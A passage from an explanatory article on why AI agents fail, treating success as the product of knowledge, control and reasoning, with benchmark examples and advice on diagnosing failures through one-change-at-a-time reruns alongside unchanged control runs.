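The gain from fixing one kind of failure depends mostly on how often that failure occurs. If *k* (knowledge) is 0.5 and the values for control and reasoning are both 0.9, the agent succeeds 41% of the time. Perfect control or perfect reasoning alone would raise this to 45%, while perfect knowledge would raise it to 81%. If *c* (control) were 0.5 and *k* were 0.9, perfect control would add 40 percentage points.

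World of Workflows resembles the case with low *k* because it hides the rules that matter, so enforcing the known ones better achieves little. ZTE's workflow has more than 200 steps, and its baseline often failed to finish them, so gates and saved progress raised completion most. In Thinkingbox, agents can find the facts and rules with their tools, and every model uses the same harness, so the remaining differences come from the models. AFT-Bench injected lost replies and outdated records, which require execution control, but the benefit of that control still varied by model.

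The formula also predicts how repairs combine. In ZTE's test, control multiplied the completion rate by 1.5 and knowledge by 1.2. Together they should raise it from 50% to 90% (50% × 1.5 × 1.2), which is the rate Wang and colleagues observed. For F1, the same calculation predicts 0.65, but the observed value was 0.57. The three chances are not independent, because control, knowledge and reasoning overlap.

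As models improve, *r* rises, and so does the part of *k* that depends on looking things up. This has no consistent effect on the importance of control. A better model makes fewer mistakes for a gate to catch, but a larger share of its remaining failures may have causes that reasoning cannot fix, such as a hidden rule or a reply that never arrived.

A company can look for what limits its agent by rerunning failed tasks with one thing changed at a time. The lamp shop could add lamp heights to the order record, then separately try a harness that requires a confirmed item before any refund, and then a stronger model. It also needs to rerun the same tasks with nothing changed, because an erratic agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task will complete about 70% of its failed tasks on the next attempt anyway. Without that comparison, the shop would credit those successes to whichever change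 it tried.
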